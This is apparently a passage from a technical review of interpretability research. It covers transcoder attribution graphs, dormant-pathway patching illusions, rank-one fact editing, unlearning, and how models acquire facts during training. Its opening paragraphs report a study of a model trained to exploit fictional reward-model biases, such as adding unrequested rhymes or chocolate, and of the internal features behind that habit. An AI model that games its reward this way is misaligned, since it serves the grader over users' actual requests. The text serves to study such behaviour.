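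The model added such a rhyme about 85% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responded almost exclusively to text about the fictional study or its biases, and several related features. Suppressing these features together reduced the probability of starting the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The first feature was also active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject.

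Developers had trained the model to satisfy a bias for adding chocolate to recipes. Most of the effect came through pathways other than the bias features, although suppressing those features still changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. The contrast suggests that a model can use different features to act on something it has read than to follow a habit that developers trained directly.

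### Evidence from open models

Outside researchers can repeat this kind of work on open models, but not on Haiku, because they cannot inspect its internal values. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) used a public transcoder with 426,000 features to study facts in Gemma 2 2B.

Researchers changed the model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compared graphs of its features from before and after the edit. Features for the Louvre, the Grand Palais and the French Revolution disappeared. New features responded to "in Rome, Italy", Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes, which shows that the edit brought in associations with the city as well as the word "Rome".

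Most of the raw differences were uninformative. Across 500 edits, an average of 94% of the features in the new graph counted as new. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on prompts about unedited facts and kept only features whose changes exceeded nearly all of those. This left 14% of features on the new answer's side and 3% on the old answer's side. Some of the most prominent features recurred in up to 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits, which suggests that they reflect the editing method rather than the facts.

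The researchers then activated the top 5% of new features in the unedited model for 24 facts. This raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer. Suppressing the features for the old answer worked no better than suppressing the most influential ones. The new features can evidently promote the new answer, but the experiment does not show that Gemma uses Roman history to recall that something is in Rome, because any change that makes "Rome" likely could activate Roman associations as a by-product.

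### Dependence on the dictionary

A transcoder can reveal only the concepts it has learned features for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders learned more specific features. A broad feature can also develop gaps when narrower ones take over some of its cases, leaving, for example, a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

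The graph also depends on the type of transcoder. In one set of graphs, the average path from prompt to answer had 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The simpler graph is misleading if the model actually strengthens the concept layer by layer.

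Grouping related features by hand reduces the first problem, because the claim about Dallas requires only that some set of features represents Texas. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and labels before measuring the effects of interventions, which lowers the risk of fitting the labels to the results. As with any circuit, other explanations remain possible. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore stronger evidence than the number of steps in a graph, because it occurred in the original model.

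### Missing parts of the computation

Error terms contribute to the answer but have no interpretable content, and the graph cannot show what produced them. In one example from the 18-layer model, features supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes. They accounted for only 61% by a stricter measure, which follows influence from the prompt to the answer. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show why Haiku refused.

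The method also doesn't explain how the model computes its attention weights, because it holds them fixed. Asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B but did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because that knowledge influenced where the attention heads attended.

Friedman and Song ran into the same problem after editing facts. The transcoder accounted for much less of the path to the answer on prompts about the edited fact, but about as much as before on other prompts. Training the transcoder further did not reverse the drop.

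Interventions partly address these objections, because if changing a feature alters the output as expected, that feature has a real effect even if the graph is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of removing it, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. But predictions were much less accurate many layers after an intervention. The graphs are useful for choosing which concepts to test, but less reliable as complete accounts of a computation.

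### Patches that open a dormant pathway

An intervention on a direction can also change the answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first changes with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The patch splits the difference of 4 in the first unit equally between the two, so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5,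 the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They trained a direction in the eighth MLP layer to carry the order of the names. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect of patching fell to 13.5%. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

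Researchers found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one of these directions could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the entire MLP layer containing it had a negligible effect. An experimenter who tested only the direction might conclude that the layer stored the tower's location.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for these illusions also rejects genuine mechanisms. For example, in the toy network, the third unit's own direction has a part that cannot affect the output. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. They also regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued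 that a large shift in the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer, because several components contribute to that answer.

The objection weakens the test that removes part of a direction, but it does not explain the difference between patching that direction and patching the whole layer. If patching a whole layer has no effect and patching one direction in it has a large effect, other information in the layer must normally cancel that direction's influence. The direction may well contain the information, but the layer as a whole does not pass it on to the answer.

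Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that when a hidden state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects are approximately additive:

effect of the whole state ≈ effect of one direction + effect of everything else

A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. In a small Qwen2.5 model judging film reviews, a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did, so the rest must have moved it back by about twice the whole state's effect. The researchers found this direction with distributed alignment search, the method used in the grammar studies, whose training usually rewards larger effects without limit. When they trained the direction to match the total effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.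 They recommend reporting the effect of the whole state alongside that of any learned part.

Transcoder features avoid one cause of this inflation because they are trained to imitate MLP outputs, not to change the answer. The choice of intervention can still reintroduce some of it. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and many of the experiments on Haiku pushed features well beyond their normal activity. Patching the whole hidden state at the same place with its natural value from the other prompt would show how much of the effect the model itself produces there.

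## Editing the weights to test where facts are stored

Patching doesn't change a network's weights, so it cannot determine whether a middle MLP layer stores a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues therefore followed their tracing experiments with a test that edits the weights. If middle MLP layers store facts, the right edit to one of them should make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other facts.

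### Rank-one model editing

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into activations of the layer's inner units, and the second turns those activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. The activations are the key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value it returns. In this view, the model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle" because W converts the key for "Space Needle" into a value that leads to that output.

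Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The experimenter runs the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the inner units' activations at the last token of the name, where causal tracing had found the largest MLP effect. The activations depend partly on the preceding words, so the key, k\*, is an average over 50 short random openings.
2. **Find the value.** An optimization procedure searches for an output vector, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A penalty discourages any change to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The weights do not change in this step.
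3. **Change the matrix.** The experimenter calculates the new matrix that turns k\* into exactly v\* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C summarizes how strongly the inner units are active, and how often together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is the product of a single column and a single row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix, hence the name rank-one model editing (ROME). For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction but only by a fraction of the distance:

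fraction = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k ÷ k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

For the Space Needle's own key, the fraction is 1. C reduces the edit's effect on inner units that more of the model's text depends on. For example, a layer might have two uncorrelated inner units whose average squared activations are 4 and 1. If "Space Needle" activates both at strength 1, a subject that activates only the busier unit at that strength gets 20% of the change, and one that activates only the quieter unit gets 80%.

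### Tests of the edit

Meng and colleagues first used zsRE, a set of question-and-answer facts. Each of their 10,000 records contains a fact to insert, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in GPT-2 XL. In plain fine-tuning, the experimenter trains one layer on the new statement. In MEND, a second network learns to produce the weight changes, and this version was trained on zsRE itself.

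| Method | New fact (efficacy) | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| MEND | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| Rank-one editing | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

The efficacy score proves little, because step 2 searches for a vector that produces the new answer on the same prompt the score tests. The paraphrase score is more informative, but MEND scores higher on it and doesn't rely on any theory of where facts are stored.

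The last column barely varies, even for methods that do serious damage elsewhere. zsRE draws its unrelated facts from a very wide range of subjects, whereas an imprecise edit is most likely to affect similar ones, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The unedited model also gets only about a quarter of these facts right, so editing can't lower the score much.

The CounterFact dataset from the tracing experiments addresses both problems. The new objects are false and start with low probabilities, and each record includes neighbouring subjects for which the old object is correct. An edit succeeds if the model now gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. For the neighbours, the true object should stay ahead. On 7,500 records in GPT-2 XL, the success rates were:

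| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Neighbours unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Rank-one editing | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either changes the model's answers about neighbouring subjects as well or fails to carry over to paraphrases, while rank-one editing largely avoids both problems. The contrast was sharper in GPT-J, where plain fine-tuning lowered the score on neighbouring subjects from 83.0 to 10.3 and rank-one editing lowered it only to 78.9. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician" and left the physicist Robert Millikan's field unchanged.

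The edit worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers. Paraphrase scores peaked at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But both results were averages and could peak in the middle of the network even if tracing a particular fact did not help locate where to edit it.

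### Tracing effects and edit success, fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. For each layer, they recorded the largest share of the lost probability that restoration at any token brought back. They then edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured how close the edit came to making the false answer certain:

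rewrite score = (probability after edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there. In fact the correlation at layer 6, the default for rank-one editing in GPT-J, was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 could still change them. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains:

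| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because rank-one editing averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But the result does not depend on these high scores. It also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for scores based on paraphrases and neighbours. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing the true answer or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

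Tracing helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, the task most like causal tracing, but it still added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing identifies the hidden states that carry information about a fact during a run, while editing tests where changing the weights best alters the answer. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, which turned out to be a good place to edit.

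They also suggest that an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in others. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong push towards "Paris" in layer 6 could outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute towards "Seattle". As they summarize it, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. They find this puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and they leave the hypothesis untested.

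### Edits at randomly chosen places

A successful edit is weak evidence of where information is stored if the edit can override information held elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example involving a general tendency to answer truthfully rather than a single fact. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B, a model built on Llama. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads' outputs improved the answers far more than doing the same at random heads. This would normally count as good evidence that the selected heads are special.

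They then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing either the selected heads or the random ones now worked about as well as training the whole model. Five of 24 single heads chosen at random were as effective on their own. The selected heads had seemed better mostly because the edit used on the other heads was poor.

Rank-one editing also relies on an optimized vector, so the same caution applies. A successful edit shows that a layer can supply a new answer and that later layers will use it. The high scores on neighbouring subjects also show that the layer's input distinguishes the Space Needle from similar landmarks. This supports the general idea that the model looks up facts by subject, but it does not establish that the edited layer held the original fact, which may still be intact in another layer.

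Removing a part comes closer to testing that claim. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling particular attention heads removes particular capabilities. This is evidence that the capabilities depend on those heads, but a head can be necessary without storing any facts, as with the heads that copy names.

### What follows from an edited fact

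A real change in what a model knows about the Space Needle should also alter its answers to related questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test this. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The six tests check whether:

- Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling;
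- the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's;
- the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe;
- the new brother also appears under Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson;
- Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, is still his sister;
- Prince's mother is unchanged.

Three popular editing methods changed the target fact in five models but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. The models could therefore infer at least some of the fact's consequences when it was in the prompt, but often failed to when an edit had inserted it.

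He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, looked at how the edited layer affects such failures in GPT-J. To say which country the world's tallest building is in, a model must recall that the building is the Burj Khalifa and then that the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers edited either the first of these facts or the second, and GPT-J had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. The table gives its accuracy on the edited fact alone, in new wording, and on the combined question:

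| Edited layers | First fact alone | Combined question | Second fact alone | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

After a layer 5 edit to the first fact, GPT-J also answered the unedited second question correctly 90.8% of the time. If it could chain its two answers, it would get about 84% of the combined questions right (0.925 × 0.908), but it got only 28.3% right. Some of the gap may come from GPT-J's general difficulty with two-step questions rather than from the edit.

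The two facts show opposite trends because the combined question does not name the Burj Khalifa, so the model has to identify the building in its early layers before it can look up the country. A new location for the Burj Khalifa written into layer 5 comes too early for the model to use, but it can still use one written into layer 20. The layer where a fact is stored therefore affects what the model can do with it, even when several layers work equally well for a direct question. This counts against Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well.

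Writing the second fact into six layers raised accuracy on the combined question tenfold, but it damaged other facts and made the model's writing repetitive. On CounterFact, the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 76.3 with one edited layer to 17.0 with six. According to He and colleagues, this happens because the edited signal is so strong that it obscures other information in the hidden state. That explanation fits the idea that edits override stored facts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) also describes models that can name the new prime minister after an edit but not that person's party. It addresses this by training the model further on multi-step questions built from the edited fact.

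Edits also tend to work in only one direction. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used rank-one editing to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model answered Rome when the prompt began with Canada, but still completed a sentence about Rome with Italy. Another edit did not carry over to a synonym, so the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

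These failures are weaker evidence against the storage claim than they seem. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the model appears to store the two directions of a fact separately. If so, changing the entry for Canada should not change the one for Rome. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" may also produce different keys. The failures do show that an edited entry is much narrower than a person's knowledge of the same fact.

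### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues looked for facts in units much smaller than a layer. They proposed that two to five inner units of the MLP layers, which they called knowledge neurons, express a given fact. To score a unit, their method scales its activation up from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds along the way. They then suppressed or amplified the highest-scoring units to change the model's answer.

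Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in BERT. They found one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", so the method localized grammatical number about as sharply as it had localized facts. The grammar units and the fact units were both in the top layers. Suppressing the plural unit made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not grammatically plural but tends to come before plural nouns. The unit seems to reflect which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

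Suppressing these units had little effect on the model's choices. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on one set of "this"/"these" tests, and by less on three similar sets. Editing knowledge neurons was no more effective at changing facts. In earlier tests that Niu and colleagues cite, these edits produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. In Meng and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 XL, their success rate on CounterFact was 28.7%, hardly above the unedited model's 22.2%.

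Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Part of this dispute is over what counts as knowledge. A learned tendency to put "these" before plural nouns is still knowledge in a broad sense, even if the model doesn't apply it consistently as a rule. Their evidence is stronger against the narrower claim that a handful of units contain a fact. If they did, suppressing those units should usually remove it.

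*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) continues the work on individual units, selecting them by a different technique and leaving the last layers unchanged because those layers are closely tied to general language ability. But rank-one editing does not require facts to be stored in single neurons. Its key is a pattern across all the inner units of a layer, so evidence against knowledge neurons does not count against storage in MLP layers.

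### Erasing a fact or hiding it

If an edit merely overrides a fact, the original should still be recoverable. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this in two Gemma models and Llama 3, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. They changed the sport by fine-tuning only certain parts of the network. They chose one set of parts using causal tracing and related methods, which score each part by its effect on the answer. The other set was the MLP layers where probes could first detect the athlete's sport, which the researchers call the fact-lookup layers.

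After the edits, the researchers retrained the models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the causally traced parts recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the fact-lookup layers. The fact-lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions. In models edited at the traced parts, probes could still read the old sport from early layers almost perfectly, so the edit had changed the answer without removing the old information.

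Guo and colleagues present this as a reply to Hase and colleagues, since it suggests that location does matter if researchers look for where the model retrieves a fact instead of the parts with the largest effect on the output. It also gives some support to the idea that MLP layers store facts. But the evidence comes mainly from one narrow kind of fact. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most choices of location worked about equally well. In the CounterFact experiments, none of the edited models relearned much, so retraining could not distinguish the methods.

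### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows which weights hold a fact that a model learned in ordinary training, so a failed edit may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong place. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the facts would go. They trained Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 on questions about invented authors. For some of these authors, they confined what the models learned to a random 10% of the MLP layers' value vectors, the vectors of weights that the inner units add to the output. They then tried to make the models forget those authors by changing either the same vectors or another random 10%.

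Across four methods and two models, targeting the right vectors instead of the wrong ones made no statistically significant difference to how well the model forgot the chosen authors while remembering the rest. With one common method in Llama, the score for this was 0.619 at the right vectors and 0.625 at the wrong ones. The researchers also trained the MLP outputs directly to match those of a model that had never learned about the chosen authors, and the wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

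Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of localization in *LACUNA*. They planted personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and stored each group's details in its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tested how well existing unlearning methods find the weights that hold the details to be removed. Their measure is the probability that a method's changes rank a random target weight above a random non-target weight, so guessing scores 0.5.

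For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method suppressed the addresses well but scored only 0.515. A method given the correct locations scored 0.915. It also leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses after further training on other people's details. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method was equally resistant to this leakage.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues measured how well a model forgets some facts while retaining others, but did not retrain it to see whether the forgotten facts would return. Boglioni and colleagues did, and an edit at the wrong weights could plausibly do well on the first test yet let the facts return after retraining. But their informed method also used a different training objective from the methods they compared it with, so its advantage may not come entirely from the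 location. Training an equal number of wrong weights with that objective, as Lee and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether it does.

Both studies also forced the facts into a fixed set of weights, whereas ordinary training can change every weight for every fact. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. They suggest confining sensitive information to chosen weights during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

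## Tracing knowledge while a model is being trained

Some researchers plant facts in chosen weights to see what happens when they control where a model stores them. Others let training change all the weights, save checkpoints (copies of the model part-way through training), and look for the stage at which a fact appears. This is hard with ordinary text. Thousands of training documents may mention the Space Needle, so nobody can tell which of them the model learned its city from, or whether it inferred the city from something else.

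Researchers can remove most of this uncertainty by training a model on invented facts. If they make up a person named James Frida Zhu, who was born in Shanghai and has a degree in statistics, they know how often text about Zhu appeared in training, in what wording and at which steps. If a program assigns the birthplace and the degree at random, the model can't infer one from the other, or either from the name.

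### Three phases of learning

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer only on such biographies. It had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. The standard population was 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 of them in training and kept the other five for testing.

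The new wording in the test matters a great deal because a model that has read a fact in only one form may have learned little more than the sentence. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained Pythia 160M on similar biographies. When each person had only one biography, the model got the first token of an attribute right 95.8% of the time in the training text but 15.4% in new wording. With five biographies per person, the figures were 95.4% and 94.7%.

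Zucchet and colleagues measured knowledge by the model's loss on the attribute, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. If there are 100 possible majors, a model that knows the list but nothing about Zhu gives each major a probability of 1%, so its loss is ln 100, or about 4.6. The "no knowledge" baseline is the average of such losses over all six attributes, and a model can beat it only by learning something about particular people.

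Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned which values each attribute can take, and its loss fell to the baseline.
2. The loss stayed there, on a plateau, with almost no correct answers.
3. The loss fell below the baseline as the model began to link people to their attributes.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the model seems to need a certain number of examples of each person before it can learn that the attributes belong to individuals. The three phases also appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network, which has no attention heads.

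Repeating some people more often than others shortened the plateau. In one experiment with 128,000 people, the researchers trained the model on a subset first and then on everyone, and it reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 people got 97.7% of their attributes right, or about 63% for the full population. Training on a subset first therefore helped the model learn about the rest, which suggests that it develops a general ability to recall during the plateau.

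### Borrowed attention patterns

The loss curve is flat during the plateau, so it can't show what changes in the model. Zucchet and colleagues proposed that the attention heads are learning to attend from the attribute back to the person's name. Until they do, the error signal that adjusts the weights is spread over irrelevant words, and the MLP layers can do little to associate the name with the attribute.

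They tested this with a method they call attention patching:

1. Train a reference model and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Start a new model from the same initial weights.
3. At each training step, run a chosen checkpoint and the new model on the same biographies. In every layer, replace the new model's attention weights with the checkpoint's. The new model still has to learn everything else, including what its heads copy and what its MLP layers add.
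4. Repeat with checkpoints from different stages, and compare how well the new models learn.

The new model had no plateau when it was given attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from later checkpoints generally gave better results, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau. However, patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to words such as "holds a degree in", which reveal the type of attribute, and very little to the name.

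This differs from an ordinary indirect effect in its comparison, outcome, and mediator. Activation patching usually compares two prompts in a model with fixed weights, and the outcome is the model's answer. In attention patching, both models read the same text, what differs is how long the model supplying the patterns had trained, and the outcome is the course of an entire training run. The mediator is every attention pattern at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a single head.

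It is nevertheless good evidence that recall circuits form during the plateau. Checkpoints from the beginning and the end of the plateau answer equally badly, yet the later one's attention patterns are much more useful to a new model. These patterns can hardly contain facts about individuals, because the reference model has still learned almost none, but they show the new model which tokens to attend to.

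Zucchet and colleagues also tracked the attention weights to find out which circuit was forming. Attention from the attribute's position to the name rose throughout the plateau. The first layer had begun grouping each name's tokens much earlier, within a few hundred steps. They describe this second analysis as purely correlational, since a head can attend strongly to a name without copying anything useful from it.

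Wang and colleagues, who ran the comparison of one and five biographies, propose a mathematical explanation for the shift towards names. In their simplified one-layer Transformer, attention moves away from tokens that occur with many different answers, such as "the", and towards tokens that narrow the answer down. Measurements in one-layer models agreed with this, with correlations stronger than −0.8. But they derive this by assuming that attention stays fixed while the stored associations settle, whereas in the patching experiment useful attention patterns came first.

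### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in its training text. For these people, it could at best match the baseline. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to answer correctly about people it had been trained on, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline.

A loss above the baseline means misplaced confidence. With 100 majors, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of 4.6 whichever major is correct. A model that puts 90% on one wrong major and splits the rest evenly among the other 99 has a loss of about 6.9. The model therefore became overconfident about unknown people as it learned facts about known ones, without any later training as an assistant. It was still less confident about unknown people than about those it had read about, so its confidence partly indicated whether it had learned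 a fact.

When Zucchet and colleagues trained the finished model only on biographies of new people, it lost much of its accuracy on the original population within a few hundred steps, well before it had learned much about the new people. Its attention patterns barely changed. A small MLP network with no attention also forgot rapidly when it learned new pairs of random vectors and labels. The researchers conclude that new associations in the MLP layers corrupt the old ones. This supports the idea that MLP layers store facts, although the argument relies on elimination and an analogy with a toy network. Further training on people who had appeared only rarely in the earlier training data caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

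### Adding invented people to trained models

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training pretrained models (TinyLlama, Phi-1.5 and two sizes of GPT-2) on 10 million tokens about 50,000 people, each of whom appeared between 1 and 27 times. Most of the people were invented, but about a fifth were real celebrities with invented attributes, such as a false employer.

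The researchers wanted a circuit for every checkpoint. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its parts and Phi-1.5 has 886,597, so patching each one separately at each checkpoint would take far too long. They used edge attribution, which estimates all the effects from a few runs of the model. For a connection from one part (the sender) to another (the receiver), the estimate is:

edge score = (sender's output for another person − sender's output for this person) × average slope of the loss at the receiver

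The slope measures how quickly the loss rises when the receiver's input changes slightly. If the swap changes a sender's output by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated rise in loss is 0.6. (In the real calculation, the change and the slope are both vectors, and the products of their matching entries are added up.) A single slope can give a poor estimate, because a network's response may be flat at one point and steep a little further on. Ou and colleagues therefore averaged the slope at five points between the two prompts. Their loss is minus the logit difference between the two people's attributes, so a high score predicts that patching the connection would lower that difference and make the answer worse.

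They kept enough of the highest-scoring connections to reproduce over 70% of the full model's performance. This took about 8,000 connections in GPT-2 small (a quarter of the total) and 50,000 in Phi-1.5 (about 6%).

### Circuit entropy and its turning points

To measure how concentrated a circuit is, Ou and colleagues divide each connection's score, ignoring its sign, by the sum of all the scores. This gives a share p for each connection, and the circuit entropy is:

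entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all connections)

If all four connections in a circuit score the same, each has a share of 0.25, and the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If the scores are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94. Raising e to these powers gives 4 and about 2.6, so the second circuit is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equally important connections. Ou and colleagues kept the same number of connections at every checkpoint of a model, so a fall in entropy means that a few connections are gaining importance, not that the circuit is shrinking.

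Entropy fell in all four models, quickly at first and then slowly. The researchers call the fast phase "formation" and the slow one "optimization".

| Model | Parameters | Epochs of training | Turning point | Turning point in GPT-2 small epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 25 | Epoch 7 | 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 15 | Epoch 4 | 8 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 10 | Epoch 1 | 4 |
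| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 7 | Epoch 1 | 8 |

An epoch is one pass through the training text. Measured in epochs, the larger models reach the turning point much sooner, but they also trained on smaller batches and so updated their weights more often per epoch. The last column adjusts for this using the batch sizes and text lengths that Ou and colleagues list, which removes most of the difference. The learning rates also differed, so we can conclude little from the experiment about whether larger models form these circuits faster.

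A change in a curve's slope could just mean that training is levelling off. Ou and colleagues therefore took the sets of connections from four moments in GPT-2 small's training (the start, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end) and ran each set on its own at every checkpoint. None of them improved before the turning point. After it, the two later sets ended up 54% better on average than the two earlier ones at placing the right attribute among the top ten predictions. This test is an intervention because it removes the rest of the network, and it shows that the connections selected by the time of the turning point matter for later recall.

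### Familiar names and rare ones

Both the full models and their circuits learned invented facts about celebrities more readily than facts about invented people. Ou and colleagues conclude that a model acquires new knowledge more easily when it concerns an entity the model already knows. That agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' experiment on rarely mentioned people. One plausible reason is that the network already has a distinctive hidden state for a celebrity's name, which training can associate with a new employer. But the invented people had random combinations of first, middle and last names, and the study does not separate the effect of knowing a person from the effect of having seen the name before.

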